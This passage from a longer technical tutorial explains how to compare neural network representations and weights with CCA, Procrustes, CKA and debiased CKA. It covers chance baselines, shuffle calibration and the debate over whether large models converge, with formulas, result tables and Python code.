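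In the example, the two column spaces share the animal–vehicle direction and their remaining directions are perpendicular, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The mean of their squares, 0.5, is the subspace overlap. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA makes the same comparison but weights each direction by its variance.

CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the direction with the most. Two variants are meant to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only the top principal components needed to explain a set share of the variance, typically 99%. The result can depend heavily on that share. In the example, SVCCA gives 0.5 at 99% but 1 at 75%, because the animal–vehicle direction explains 80% of the variance and is the only one kept at 75%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but weights each correlation by how much that direction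 contributes to one model's activations. In the example, it gives 0.67.

CCA ignores any invertible linear change to the activations, which is defensible because the next layer's weights could undo such a change. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with this property gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. The column spaces of these representations are identical because each fills the whole space, which has one dimension per input. They also argue that how much activations vary along each direction carries information. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components, and distances between activations, which depend mostly on those components, have been useful in tasks such as image style transfer.

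### Procrustes and the shape metrics

Procrustes alignment gives a score as well as a rotation. If s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of XᵀY, the cosine after the best rotation is:

```
Procrustes cosine = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / ( ‖X‖ ‖Y‖ )
CKA               = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )
```

In the example, XᵀY has one nonzero singular value, 16, and the Procrustes cosine is 16/20 = 0.8. *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (Tang, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula under the name normalised Bures similarity, which comes from optimal transport. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) uses this connection to define the distance for networks of different widths without padding the smaller one.

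*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* places Procrustes in a family of metrics. The user chooses which alignments to allow, and the distance is the smallest angle between X and an aligned Y. Allowing only reorderings of neurons gives the strictest metric, and allowing all rotations gives Procrustes. Another parameter, α, sets how much the variances of all directions are equalised before the rotation, from not at all at α = 1 to fully at α = 0. At α = 0, the cosine of the angle is the mean canonical correlation. In the example, the angle is 37° at α = 1 and 60° at α = 0. All these angles satisfy the triangle inequality, but CKA and CCA scores do so only after one takes their arccosine.

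The table orders the scores from strictest to loosest. Shifting the mean or changing the overall scale affects none of them.

| Score | Other changes it ignores | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best one-to-one matching of neurons | Reordered neurons | 0.8 |
| PWCCA | Reordered neurons, and any invertible linear map of the model that doesn't supply the weights | 0.67 |
| Procrustes cosine | Rotations and reflections | 0.8 |
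| Linear CKA | Rotations and reflections | 0.94 |
| SVCCA | Rotations and reflections, and other linear maps that leave the kept subspace the same | 0.5 or 1 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 |

CKA and Procrustes are invariant to the same transformations but still give different results. The choice of score should therefore depend on how heavily each one weights high-variance directions, as well as on its invariances.

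### The matching-layers test

The original case for CKA rested largely on a sanity check. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For every layer of one network, they picked the most similar layer of another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. They repeated this with ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. The Transformer activations were taken after each sublayer's output is added to the residual stream.

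| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA, mean squared | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 98.1 |

The convolutional network results in the left column made CKA popular. CCA did no better there than guessing among the nine layers, which would be right 11% of the time. In the Transformer results in the right column, which people cite much less often, linear CKA does worse than all three versions of CCA. The number of inputs may explain part of the reversal. An early layer of these convolutional networks produces 16,384 numbers per image, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so CCA is close to the point where it breaks down. The Transformer test used 75,804 tokens and much narrower layers.

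### Whether the scores track behaviour

The layer-matching test relies on the intuition that layers at the same depth should be alike. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) wanted a test with a measurable right answer. They argue that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes.

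In one experiment, researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer, starting with the weakest. After each deletion they trained a probe (a linear classifier on the activations) to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the change as detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two BERTs trained from different seeds. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes detected it after about 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

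PWCCA failed in the opposite way. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT.

For the main benchmark, Ding and colleagues chose the representation with the highest accuracy on a task from a large set as a reference, then tested whether representations further from it also differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

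| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed and layer depth | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Inferences where shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

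Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes as the most consistent score. It is, but the three scores' averages over the language tests are close (0.58, 0.56 and 0.54), so the choice of score matters less than the kind of difference one wants to detect. All three scores nearly fail in the last two rows. The third row is more encouraging, because the activations came from ordinary text while the accuracies came from an unusual test set.

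Defenders of CKA can reply that it is meant to measure whether two models place the same inputs close together, which deleting weak components hardly changes, and not what a probe could extract. I think this reply is fair, but it means that a CKA near 1 is poor evidence that two layers contain the same information, although it is commonly used as such.

### Moving CKA without changing the function

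Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that CKA can fall sharply when little of importance has changed. They move some rows of a copy of X a distance c in one direction, and derive the limit of CKA between the original and the copy as c grows. If only one of n rows moves, and that row has typical length, the limit is about √d/n, where d is the effective rank of X based on squared singular values. With 10,000 inputs and an effective rank of 100, moving one input's row far enough can lower CKA to about 0.001. In the four-photograph example, moving the truck's row far enough lowers it to 0.40.

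They also moved all the activations of one class at a time in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved activations fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image had the same effect, but only over a much greater distance.

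Davari and colleagues trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike under CKA, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers form a picture of a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%.

Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that these transformations may never arise in many applications. Ordinary training doesn't optimise for goblins or produce the elephants described earlier. Davari and colleagues worry more about models whose training nobody controlled or documented, such as those downloaded from the internet. Outliers do occur naturally, though. They cite earlier work that traced large blocks of similar layers in very wide or deep networks to a few dominant inputs.

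The Procrustes cosine shares CKA's weakness, and the same single outlier among 10,000 inputs would lower it to about 0.01. CCA would barely change, because moving one input changes at most one dimension of the column space, but it counts noise as heavily as signal. A practical check is to recompute CKA without the inputs that have the longest centred activation vectors. If the score changes much, it reflects those few inputs more than the rest.

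CKA can also be high for networks that have learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored relatively high in both comparisons, although their filters looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the effect seems to depend on the architecture. A likely cause is that early layers preserve many of the similarities between the raw images, whatever their weights. Regressing the raw inputs' similarity matrix out of both Gram matrices before comparing them reduces this problem.

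### Which score wins where

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a measure's score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual outputs between models that differ only in their random seed. Three check whether the score can group models by the number of random labels they were trained on, the artificial shortcuts in their training data, or the amount of augmentation (altered copies of the training inputs). The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

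The table shows results for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet-18 on images. Jaccard similarity is the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. The three grouping tests use the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the other tests use rank correlations.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
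| Accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.33 / −0.02 |
| Outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 | −0.32 / 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

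No similarity measure is best for every type of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity does best on images. Small changes in how the activations are prepared can matter as much as the choice of measure. Procrustes scores 0.49 at detecting random labels in BERT when the activations are first scaled to a common norm, but 0.86 when they aren't, so the size of the activations must carry information that the scaling removes.

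The benchmark is limited to classifiers, and all its tests except the layer test use only the last hidden layer. It may also penalize a similarity measure for correctly distinguishing two models that behave alike but work differently inside.

Later tests haven't produced a general winner either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reuses this benchmark and that of Ding and colleagues to test a new family of measures, and reports that performance depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) finds that measures allowing less flexible alignments are better at separating families of models. It acknowledges that models from different families may have converged, in which case separating them would be a mistake.

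Measured similarity also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether pairs of vision models that look similar on one dataset also look similar on another. This consistency depends mainly on the models' training objectives, and less on their architecture or size. A CKA value therefore describes a pair of models on a particular set of inputs, and it is easy to check whether the similarity holds on a second dataset.

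One can also decompose the Gram matrix instead of reducing it to one number. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) splits the similarity matrices of 162 models, computed on 22,248 photographs, into 50 dimensions each and measures how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. Human raters could not make sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. Yet the less shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity matrix as the widely shared ones. An intermediate CKA can therefore result from close agreement on some features and none on others, as in the example of the four photographs.

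### From activations back to weights

Suppose two models share coordinates, and one layer receives the same activations X in both and produces the same outputs. If the layer is linear, with weights W_A and W_B, then:

```
X W_Aᵀ = X W_Bᵀ,   so   X (W_A − W_B)ᵀ = 0
```

If the two matrices give identical outputs on X, they must agree on every direction that the rows of X span, but can differ in any way on the rest. For example, if the layer has 768 inputs but the recorded activations span only 200 directions, the weights can differ along the other 568. When the outputs agree only approximately, the weights can also differ more along directions in which the activations vary little. Along a direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, they can differ 100 times as much for the same output error.

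For separately trained models of equal width, a CKA of exactly 1 means that a rotation or reflection and a change of scale turn one model's centred activations into the other's. If this holds both before and after a linear layer, the two weight matrices are equal, up to such changes, on the directions in which the layer's inputs vary. CKA doesn't give the rotations, so comparing the weights still requires a Procrustes fit. The conclusion doesn't follow from a CKA of 0.94, which the two models in the example reach with half of their features unrelated.

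Residual connections weaken the inference further. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream after the layer resembles the stream before it almost regardless of the layer's weights. Suppose two models have the same incoming stream X, and their layers add outputs F_A and F_B in directions perpendicular to it. The outgoing Gram matrices are XXᵀ + F_AF_Aᵀ and XXᵀ + F_BF_Bᵀ. If the added outputs are a fifth as large as the stream, their Gram matrices have about 4% of its norm. If these are also perpendicular to XXᵀ and to each other, the CKA of the outgoing streams is:

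```
1 / (1 + 0.04²) = 0.998
```

The two layers have nothing in common, and a CKA of their outputs alone, F_A and F_B, would be 0. Kornblith and colleagues saw the architecture's influence in a residual image classifier, where activations taken after the additions resembled each other but those taken inside the blocks did not. It is therefore better to compare layers using each layer's output before it is added to the residual stream.

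The same caution applies to successive layers of one model. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes high CKA among late layers as evidence that they refine the representation little, but notes that high CKA doesn't show that they are identity maps. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations can test this interpretation. When Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

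## What score unrelated maps would get

Each score has its own chance baseline, so 0.15 between two attention heads can be far above chance on one score and about what two random heads would get on another. For scores computed from weights, the baseline follows from the shapes and singular values of the matrices. For scores computed from activations, it also depends on the number of inputs.

### Matrix cosine and subspace overlap

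To calculate a baseline, one first has to define "unrelated". Let A and B be m × n matrices, and turn B's input and output directions by two independent random rotations that leave its singular values alone. The inner product is still the sum over pairs of pieces given earlier:

```
tr(AᵀB) = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ τⱼ (uᵢ·pⱼ)(vᵢ·qⱼ)
```

Each of these cosines is negative as often as positive, so the average is 0. The squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, because the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1 and no component is favoured. When the sum is squared, the products of different terms average to 0, which leaves:

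```
E[ tr(AᵀB)² ] = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ² τⱼ² × (1/m)(1/n) = ‖A‖²‖B‖² / (mn)
```

The matrix cosine of unrelated matrices therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(mn), whatever their singular values. For 768 × 768 matrices, the standard deviation is 1/768, or 0.0013. It is the same for OV matrices of rank 128 as for full-rank matrices. Very low rank changes only the tails of the distribution. The score for two rank-one matrices is a product of two cosines, so unusually large values are more common than under a normal distribution.

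Subspace overlap can't be negative, so its baseline is above 0. If P_B projects onto a k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions, its average over all rotations must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is k, so the multiple is k/d:

```
E[overlap] = tr( P_A × (k/d) I ) / k = k/d
```

For k = 128 and d = 768, the average is k/d, or 0.167, and the standard deviation is about √2(1 − k/d)/d, or 0.0015. The usual reference value for LoRA updates, r/d_in, is the same average with k = r and d = d_in.

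### Gram matrices of random heads

Bushnaq and colleagues derive the baseline for the cosine of two read Gram matrices. They take two value projections, W_a and W_b, each with d_head rows and d_model columns of independent standard normal entries, and form M = WᵀW for each. Such an M follows what statisticians call a Wishart distribution. The derivation has four steps:

1. The two matrices are independent, so the expected cosine is the squared norm of the average of M/‖M‖.
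2. Rotating the input coordinates doesn't change the distribution of M, so that average is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its squared norm is (E[tr M / ‖M‖])² / d_model.
3. Each diagonal entry of M is a sum of d_head squared normal variables, with mean d_head and mean square d_head² + 2d_head. The trace is therefore close to d_head × d_model.
4. Each off-diagonal entry has mean square d_head. Adding up all the entries gives ‖M‖² ≈ d_model d_head (d_model + d_head + 1).

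Substituting the last two results into the second gives:

```
E[cos(M_a, M_b)] ≈ d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1) = 128/897 = 0.1427
```

A simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value to four decimals.

| Score, for d_model = 768 and d_head = 128 | Average by chance | Standard deviation | A score of 0.15 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix cosine | 0 | 0.0013 | 115 standard deviations above average |
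| Subspace overlap | 0.167 | 0.0015 | Slightly below average |
| Cosine of read Gram matrices | 0.143 | 0.0016 | Slightly above average |

In matrices this large, the spreads are so small that almost any departure from chance is statistically significant. Even the gap between 0.143 and 0.15 is more than four standard deviations, so the size of a gap is more informative than its significance.

Trained heads rarely have the singular values of a random matrix, and this changes the Gram baseline. Let G_A and G_B be two d × d Gram matrices, and turn the second by a random rotation R. The average of RG_BRᵀ is (tr G_B/d) I, so:

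```
E[cos(G_A, RG_BRᵀ)] = √(r_A r_B) / d,   where r = (tr G)² / ‖G‖²
```

Here r is the effective rank based on squared singular values, which many papers call the participation ratio. If all k nonzero singular values are equal, r is k and the formula gives k/d again. For the random value projections, r is about 110, which gives a baseline of 0.143. Multiplying a random value projection by a random output matrix makes the singular values less equal, so for a random OV matrix r falls to about 96 and the baseline to 0.125. Two trained heads with r = 40 have a baseline of 0.05, so a Gram cosine of 0.143 between them would be almost three times the chance level.

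### CKA between unrelated activations

With activations there is a natural way to break the relationship between two models: shuffle the inputs of one of them, so that its response to one photograph is paired with the other model's response to a different photograph. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all orderings of n inputs:

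```
E[CKA] = √(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1)
```

This is the formula for weights with n − 1 in place of d, and r comes from the centred Gram matrices of the activations. The proof is similar. Averaged over all orderings, a centred Gram matrix has diagonal entries that all equal one another and off-diagonal entries that all equal one another, and its rows still add up to 0.

In the earlier example with four photographs, r is 1.47 for both models, so the baseline is 1.47/3 = 0.49, which makes the models' CKA of 0.94 look less impressive. Of the 24 possible orderings of the photographs, 8 give a CKA of 0.94 or more, so this score is indistinguishable from chance with only four inputs.

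The baseline for purely random activations depends on the widths of the two layers, d₁ and d₂. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation from earlier work on the RV coefficient:

```
CKA ≈ √( d₁/(d₁ + n + 1) × d₂/(d₂ + n + 1) )
```

For equal widths this is the Wishart formula, with the number of inputs in place of d_model. It is roughly d/n when inputs far outnumber neurons, and it approaches 1 when neurons far outnumber inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two random layers of width 768 score 0.43 and two of width 4,096 score 0.80. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than their width allows. If r is 50 for both models, the baseline with 1,024 inputs is 0.05 at any width.

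Width also inflates the score of models that do have something in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that in a simple Gaussian model with a shared signal, measured CKA tends to 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the signal. If c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the measured value in their model is approximately:

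```
CKA ≈ (d + cn) / (d + n)
```

With c = 0.25, a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs, this is 0.85.

### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes mostly from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Entry i on the diagonal is the squared length of the activation vector for input i, which is positive in every model. The products of matching diagonal entries therefore add a positive amount to the numerator of CKA even if the models are unrelated.

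Debiased CKA leaves the diagonals out and adjusts the centring to match. It replaces each inner product in the formula with an unbiased estimate of the value for unlimited inputs, a quantity known as HSIC. It is still a matrix cosine, and in Python it needs only a few more lines than the standard version:

```python
def debiased_cka(X, Y):              # at least four inputs
    def prepare(Z):
        K = Z @ Z.T
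        np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
        n = len(K)
        row = K.sum(axis=1) / (n - 2)
        K = K - row[:, None] - row[None, :] + K.sum() / ((n - 1) * (n - 2))
        np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
        return K
    return matrix_cosine(prepare(X), prepare(Y))
```

The debiased score can be negative. Shi and colleagues prove that, for n inputs, its average over all orderings of the inputs is 0 and its standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))). The standard deviation is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. For the example with only four photographs it is 0.71, so the debiased score of 0.88 is no better evidence than the original 0.94.

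Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows. One matrix had 1,024 columns and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed at zero, while standard CKA rose with the number of columns, from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the approximation above. They then compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. With MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, standard CKA was as high for shuffled recordings as for correctly matched ones. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and showed no alignment for the matched MEG data, but it showed a small positive alignment for the fMRI scans.

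The same bias affects attempts to detect whether one language model was copied from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that fingerprints based on standard CKA are biased because they typically use few inputs and wide layers. Unrelated random representations got high scores, and debiasing largely removed the effect. The correction hardly matters when there are enough inputs. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compares two trained Pythia models on 16,000 tokens per layer and gets 0.898 with both standard and debiased CKA.

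Despite its name, debiased CKA is a biased estimator, because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates and such ratios are generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that no unbiased estimator exists for either CKA or the squared Procrustes distance.

A second bias appears if the researcher observes only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. If the full representations have effective dimensions γ₁ and γ₂, and the samples contain Q₁ and Q₂ neurons, the true value shrinks by a factor of about:

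```
1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) )
```

Two identical representations of dimension 300, each sampled through 200 neurons, would score about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. The correction matters most for brain recordings, which include only a tiny share of the neurons. A researcher who has recorded every neuron in both layers, and wants to compare only those two layers, doesn't need it.

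### Calibration by shuffling

Most scores have no debiased version. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any of them:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's activations and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. They use K = 200.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, and find the threshold τ below which 95% of them lie. For K = 200 this is the 191st score in ascending order.
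4. Compute the p-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, divided by K + 1.
5. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative.

The last step maps a chance-level score to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. The Gaussian model above helps justify dividing by 1 − τ. In that model, the baseline is b = d/(d + n) and the measured CKA is b + c(1 − b), so (CKA − b)/(1 − b) recovers c. In general, the calibrated score does not estimate the true CKA, and it depends on the chosen percentile.

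Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they score every pair and report the best score. This inflates the result further, because more pairs give more chances of a high score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, but with 1,024 inputs, luck alone would typically add only about 0.01 to the best score. Differences in baseline between layers are a greater problem, because the best score tends to come from layers with a high baseline.

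The shuffled scores must therefore go through the same search. For each shuffle, one applies the same new order to every layer of the second model, scores all the layer pairs again and keeps the best score. The threshold comes from these best scores. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, scores still rose with the number of layers when each pair was calibrated before taking the maximum.

The 5% limit on false positives holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not exchangeable, because their activations resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling whole groups in such cases. For language models, the simplest option is often to keep one token, or one average, per document.

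### The claimed convergence of large models

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models were more similar to vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. They took the best pair of layers, as the original study had, and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. Nearest-neighbour overlap in the table is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level for k neighbours and n inputs is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on width.

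| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but disagree on the distances. Saying that the CKA trend largely disappeared is a little strong, given a correlation of 0.45.

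Two replies defend more of the original claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. To separate these two differences, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. The overlap between two models' trees kept rising with model size after calibration. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match, and the same happened with neighbours. On this account, models converge on relations between inputs both globally and locally, and much less on distances.

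Shi and colleagues object to the calibration itself because they found that the threshold follows the layers with the highest baseline, which may not be the layers that produced the best raw score. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.40, and a large one has 0.70 and 0.60. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.25. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision models.

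| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that the question of global convergence is still open. Their evidence is limited, since two of the families have only three sizes each. It also depends on how the activations are prepared. In BLOOMZ at middle depth, scaling them differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00. They also question the spanning-tree result, because about 88% of the links that two trees share simply join an input to its nearest neighbour.

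Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the local agreement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, they argue that ten neighbours among 1,024 images are not very local, since a car's neighbour may be any other vehicle if the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though it stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the set. The lower score is still far above chance, but they point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

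*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a stricter shuffle that replaces each caption with one like it instead of a random one. Most of the CKA above chance remains, although human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong. CKA between vision and language models thus mostly measures agreement about broad categories.

Calibration does not necessarily remove high CKA scores. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports that similarity among vision models survived it on 13,394 images. A raw CKA trend is weak evidence that similarity grows with model size, and the trend's disappearance after a search over layers is weak evidence that it doesn't. Debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance avoids both problems.

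### Null models for weights

A comparison of weights has no inputs to shuffle, so the researcher must decide what counts as an unrelated pair of maps, and which question the comparison tests depends on that choice.

| Null model | How to build it | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rotations | Rotate B's input and output directions, keeping its singular values | Do the directions agree more than those of arbitrary maps with the same strengths? |
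| Rotations within subspaces | Rotate B's directions only within its own read and write subspaces | Given these subspaces, do the maps pair directions in the same way? |
| Data-weighted random matrices | Weight random matrices by the real activations before scoring them | Do the maps agree more than random maps that receive the same activations? |
| Untrained networks | Score the corresponding maps at initialisation | Did training produce the similarity? |
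| Mismatched layers | Score A against other maps in B's model | Is the match specific to this pair? |

For unweighted scores, random rotations need no simulation, because the formulas above give their averages. They are also easy to simulate for any other score:

```python
from scipy.stats import ortho_group

def rotation_null(A, B, score, draws=200):
    m, n = B.shape
    return [score(A, ortho_group.rvs(m) @ B @ ortho_group.rvs(n))
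            for _ in range(draws)]
```

Rotating within the subspaces is useful when two maps clearly share them. If two OV matrices of rank 128 have the same read and write subspaces, random pairings give a matrix cosine with a standard deviation of 1/128, or about 0.008. This is six times the spread for arbitrary directions.

Data weighting can raise a baseline enormously. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore give random matrices the same weighting as the real ones and estimate the baseline by simulation. A rough formula comes from putting the effective dimension of the activations, r, in place of d_model:

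```
E[cos of data-weighted read Gram matrices] ≈ d_head / (r + d_head + 1)
```

If the activations have an effective dimension of 20, two random heads score about 0.86, because both respond mostly to the few directions in which the activations vary. The data-weighted matrix cosine still averages 0, but its standard deviation rises to about 1/√(mr), where m is the number of outputs and r is the effective dimension. With 768 outputs, that is 0.008. Comparing a weighted score with an unweighted baseline would make almost any pair of heads look related.

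Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the method of comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed one language model twice, with different random seeds, into rank-one pieces. For each piece, they found the most similar one in the other decomposition. The best-matching output directions had an average cosine of 0.48, compared with 0.13 before training. The best-matching whole pieces averaged 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training, so they scored lower but exceeded their baseline by a much larger factor. A baseline of 0.13 is unsurprising for a best match, because the best of 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.12.

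For activations, an untrained network is a stricter test than shuffling, because it still receives the same inputs. In *Wiring Beats Blending*, the larger Pythia model had a debiased CKA of 0.057 with an untrained copy of the smaller one, whereas shuffling would give 0 on average. The difference presumably comes from similarities between inputs that any network of this design preserves, such as the resemblance between two occurrences of the same word. The test is uninformative for weights if both models started from the same initialisation, because their untrained maps are identical.

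Comparing mismatched layers is the best check for features that all trained maps share. Many layers may write strongly to the same few coordinates of the residual stream, so that every pair of maps scores above the random-rotation baseline. If layer 5 of one model scores 0.30 against layer 5 of the other and 0.28 against layers 10 to 20, little of the match is specific to layer 5. Neighbouring layers often do similar work, so including them among the mismatched layers can make a real match look weak.

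Maps from any null model must go through every step that the real maps went through, including any alignment, neuron matching or choice of the best layer.

### What to report with a score

A reader needs the following to judge a similarity score:

- The exact formula, including any centring, weighting or debiasing, and the treatment of biases and normalisation scales.
- The shapes of the matrices, their norms, and their effective ranks or the number of directions kept.
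- The inputs used, if any: how many, from which dataset, and how many separate documents or images they come from.
- How the two models came to share coordinates, and which data or weights determined the alignment.
- Every choice made by looking at scores, such as the best layer, head or match, and the number of candidates.
- The null model, the number of random draws, and the average and 95th percentile of the scores it gave.
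- The raw score next to any calibrated one.
- A reference for a high score, such as the one that two training runs of the same model get.

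## Comparing attention heads and circuit components

Two attention heads in the same layer use the same residual stream coordinates, so researchers can compare their weights without fitting an alignment. They usually do this to learn whether heads that attend to the same tokens also move the same information.

### Four scores for a pair of heads

The comparison brings together several tools from earlier sections:

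1. Form each head's OV matrix, W_O W_V, with any normalisation scales multiplied into W_V.
2. Compute the matrix cosine of the two OV matrices.
3. Record the activations that enter the layer, before those scales, and weight both OV matrices by them.
4. Compute the matrix cosine again on the weighted matrices, along with the cosines of their read and write Gram matrices.
5. Put pairs of random heads of the same shape through the same steps.

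In Python, with the functions defined earlier:

```python
def compare_heads(a, b, X):            # each head is a pair (W_O, W_V)
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    _, d, Zt = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
    A, B = [(O @ V @ Zt.T) * d for O, V in (a, b)]
    return {"raw": matrix_cosine(a[0] @ a[1], b[0] @ b[1]),
            "weighted": matrix_cosine(A, B),
            "read": read_gram_cosine(A, B),
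            "write": read_gram_cosine(A.T, B.T)}
```

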